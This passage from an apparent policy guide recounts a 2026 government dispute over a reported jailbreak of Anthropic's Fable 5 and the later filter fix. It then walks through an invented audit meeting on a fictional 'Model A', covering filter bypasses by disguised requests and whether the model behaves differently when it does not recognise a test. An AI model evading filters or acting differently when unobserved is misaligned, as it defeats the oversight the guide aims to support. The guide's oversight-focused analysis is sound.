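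Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She does not work for Anthropic, but Anthropic gave her the report, so officials would want a second reader they had chosen.

On the published evidence, Anthropic has the better case about what Amazon's report contained. It named the models it compared, so anyone with the report can test its claim, while the government has published no analysis in reply. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and its comparison covers only the results in the report, so it can't rule out that someone could have extended the method to do something worse. An official who feared that could reasonably have wanted the model offline while specialists investigated.

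A single meeting could have settled the narrower question of whether Fable 5 gave more help than a rival's public model. Amazon's researchers, Anthropic's engineers and government testers could have run the same requests on both models and seen the result within hours.

#### From the Washington meetings to the restoration

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. They were due to meet Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026). Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place. Press accounts differ on what the government wanted. Some said it demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible at present. But a US official told the Financial Times that fixing the reported bypass might be enough.

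Negotiations resumed under Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer (The Straits Times, *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*). On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore returned first, to users the government had vetted. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

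Fable came back with a new filter. By Anthropic's own figure, the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases, but the company did not say how many trials it ran. The figure covers one known technique, so it is a much narrower claim than the invented claim 2 about Model A. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter flags more harmless coding requests than before, but gives no rate.

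CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both sets were "extraordinarily strong", but it does not attribute the 99 per cent figure to CAISI. An official who read only that "CAISI tested the fix" might easily assume that the government had confirmed that figure.

Anthropic also promised the Commerce Department that it would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

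| Question | Who checked it | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bypass work? | Amazon found it; Anthropic confirmed some results | Amazon's report |
| Did it give more help than other public models would? | Anthropic tested several models and says no; the government said yes | The government's analysis and Anthropic's full results |
| Does the new filter stop it? | Anthropic says in over 99 per cent of cases; CAISI tested the safeguards | The number of trials, the rate of false alarms and CAISI's findings |
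| Did a group linked to China use the bypass? | The government suspected so, according to press reports | Any evidence; Anthropic says officials never raised it |
| What would count as a breach of Anthropic's promises? | Nobody outside the talks | Detailed terms, if they exist |

CAISI can publish its evaluations, and eight days after the controls ended it released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model. It appears to have published nothing comparable on Fable 5. An opinion article in Mint called the agreements behind the reversal "largely a mystery". The secrecy continued after the dispute. The White House met developers on 4 August about a framework for future reviews, and a policy researcher quoted in SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) called it "baffling" that the rules were secret.

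Anthropic has since proposed a scale for the severity of a jailbreak, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Officials can already put its four questions to anyone who brings them an alarming example:

- How much more can the user do than with tools that are already available?
- For how many different harmful tasks does the technique work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the result into an attack?
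- How easily could someone else find the technique?

The scale comes from companies that would benefit from a calmer response to jailbreaks. But its first question is the one the government and Anthropic disagreed about in June, and officials could have asked it before the order.

### Experts, classified briefings and confidential files

Few officials can judge the answers to such questions without help. The Office of Technology Assessment used to advise the US Congress, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Committees can now ask the Government Accountability Office, which has scientists and engineers on its staff. Agencies in other countries might borrow an expert from a government testing institute, a national laboratory or a university.

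For a meeting like the one on Model A, officials need at least a specialist who has tested AI models and an auditor who can read company records. A biologist with a security clearance should review claim 1. Since most people with the right experience work for developers, each expert should disclose any past employment, shares or consulting work involving the company or its competitors.

Classified briefings make it harder for officials to consult outside experts. Axios reports that in April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security Committee staff a classified briefing on their new cyber-capable models. OpenAI said it had held several briefings for House and Senate committees that week. In a classified briefing, people can discuss a real weakness without helping an attacker. But staff can't show their notes to outside experts who lack a clearance, and may be unable to explain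 publicly what convinced them.

A developer's classified account of its own tests deserves as much doubt as its public one, because classification doesn't make information more accurate. Staff should bring a cleared expert, leave a copy of the test conditions in the committee's secure files, and agree on one unclassified sentence that states the conclusion. If government testers have examined the same model, staff should hear from them separately.

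Confidential business material needs different rules, which the two sides should settle in writing before officials see any of it. The agreement should specify who may read each document, whether they may take notes, and when they must return or destroy copies. It should not stop officials from reporting a suspected crime or briefing their superiors. The US Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets that a company gives to a federal agency, so the developer should mark the pages that contain them instead of marking the whole dossier "confidential".

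Officials should also decline material they don't need, such as the requests that defeated Model A's filter. The auditor can number the requests and show officials only each request's number and result. Maps of the systems that hold the model's weights should stay on the developer's premises, where a cleared expert can read them.

### A two-hour meeting about Model A

Suppose that the auditor signed the report on Model A on 31 March 2027, that the developer plans to release the model on 17 May, and that officials have a meeting on 14 April. These dates, like the developer, are invented. By 7 April, the officials and their experts should have:

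- the full audit report, with any redactions marked and explained;
- the auditor's contract, its requests for access and the developer's replies;
- the system card, the slides, and the safety framework with its earlier wording;
- the hash of the audited model file and a dated list of filter settings, instructions and tools;
- the list of internal deployments and an index to the computing records;
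- the incident log, with personal details removed.

The developer should bring someone who can open the records and someone with the authority to delay the release. Officials can skip the opening presentation, since they already have the slides.

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Introductions, rules on confidentiality, questions 1 and 2 |
| 10–40 | Questions 3 to 6, with the documents on the table |
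| 40–65 | Officials draw ten deployments at random from the computing records; questions 7 and 8 while staff fetch the reviews |
| 65–80 | The auditor resends the six requests that got through the filter |
| 80–105 | The developer leaves; the auditor answers question 9 and repeats the answers to 2 and 6 |
| 105–110 | Officials confer with their experts |
| 110–120 | The developer returns for question 10 and agrees on dates for what is missing |

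The answers below are also invented. A good answer usually gives officials a fact or record they can check, even when the fact is unwelcome.

| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who wrote this report, and what did the developer change? | "I signed it. They asked for nine changes and we made six, all factual. Here is the list." | "It was a collaborative process." |
| 2. What did the auditor ask for and not get? | "The model's internals. We refused on 12 March because we feared a leak." | "The auditor had everything it needed." |
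| 3. Is this the version you will release? | "The model file is. We changed the filter on 2 April, so that finding has lapsed." | "It's essentially the same model." |
| 4. How many disguised requests got past the filter? | "Six of 200, or 3 per cent. Our slide should have included that." | "No filter is perfect, but ours leads the industry." |
| 5. Who set the biology threshold at 60 per cent, and when? | "Our safety committee, on 11 January, before any testing. This is the minute." | "It reflects expert consensus." |
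| 6. Why did the biology tests stop while scores were rising? | "The six weeks ran out. With more time the model might pass 60, and we can't rule that out." | "The model came in below the threshold." |
| 7. How does Model A behave when it doesn't recognise a test? | "We know little. We searched 20,000 internal runs, and the search caught 16 of 20 breaches that we had planted." | "We saw no breach in 400 runs." |
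| 8. Why are 50 deployments missing from your list? | "Teams had registered them as experiments. We have switched off the three that could change training code." | "We are strengthening our inventory process." |
| 9. To the auditor alone: what did you want to write but leave out? | "Nothing. But I wanted another month on biology, and my colleague's dissent deserves more attention than it got." | "I'd refer you to the report." |
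| 10. What result before 17 May would make you delay the release? | "A biology score of 60, or more than 1 per cent of disguised requests getting through. Our head of safety can stop it alone." | "Safety is always our first priority." |

A speaker may be evasive because they don't know the answer, because a lawyer told them to say little, or because the company is hiding something. Officials should ask who does know and by what date that person can reply. A smooth answer can also mislead, because a company can rehearse it, so officials should ask to see any meeting minutes or list that the speaker mentions.

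If any of the ten deployments has no review, the officials have confirmed the auditor's finding on claim 4 for themselves. If all ten have reviews, the auditor's finding still stands, because a random draw of ten would miss all 50 unreviewed deployments about 38 per cent of the time.

The officials should send their list of open questions within two days, while everyone remembers what they promised.

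| Date in 2027 | Who acts | What they deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | Officials | A written list of open questions, promises and records that staff could not produce |
| 21 April | Developer | The missing records, with the dates on which staff created them, and corrected slides |
| 30 April | Developer | A review of each of the 50 deployments, or proof that it has shut the deployment down |
| 10 May | Auditor | Results from fresh requests to the final filter, with crude and disguised requests reported separately |
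| 12 May | Developer's chief executive | A signed statement that the company has disclosed all relevant tests and incidents |
| 30 June | Auditor | New tests, or notice that the findings on claims 1 to 3 have lapsed |

Most officials can't stop the release if the developer misses a deadline. They can still write to the company before 17 May, list the claims they could not confirm, and ask it not to tell anyone that they confirmed them.
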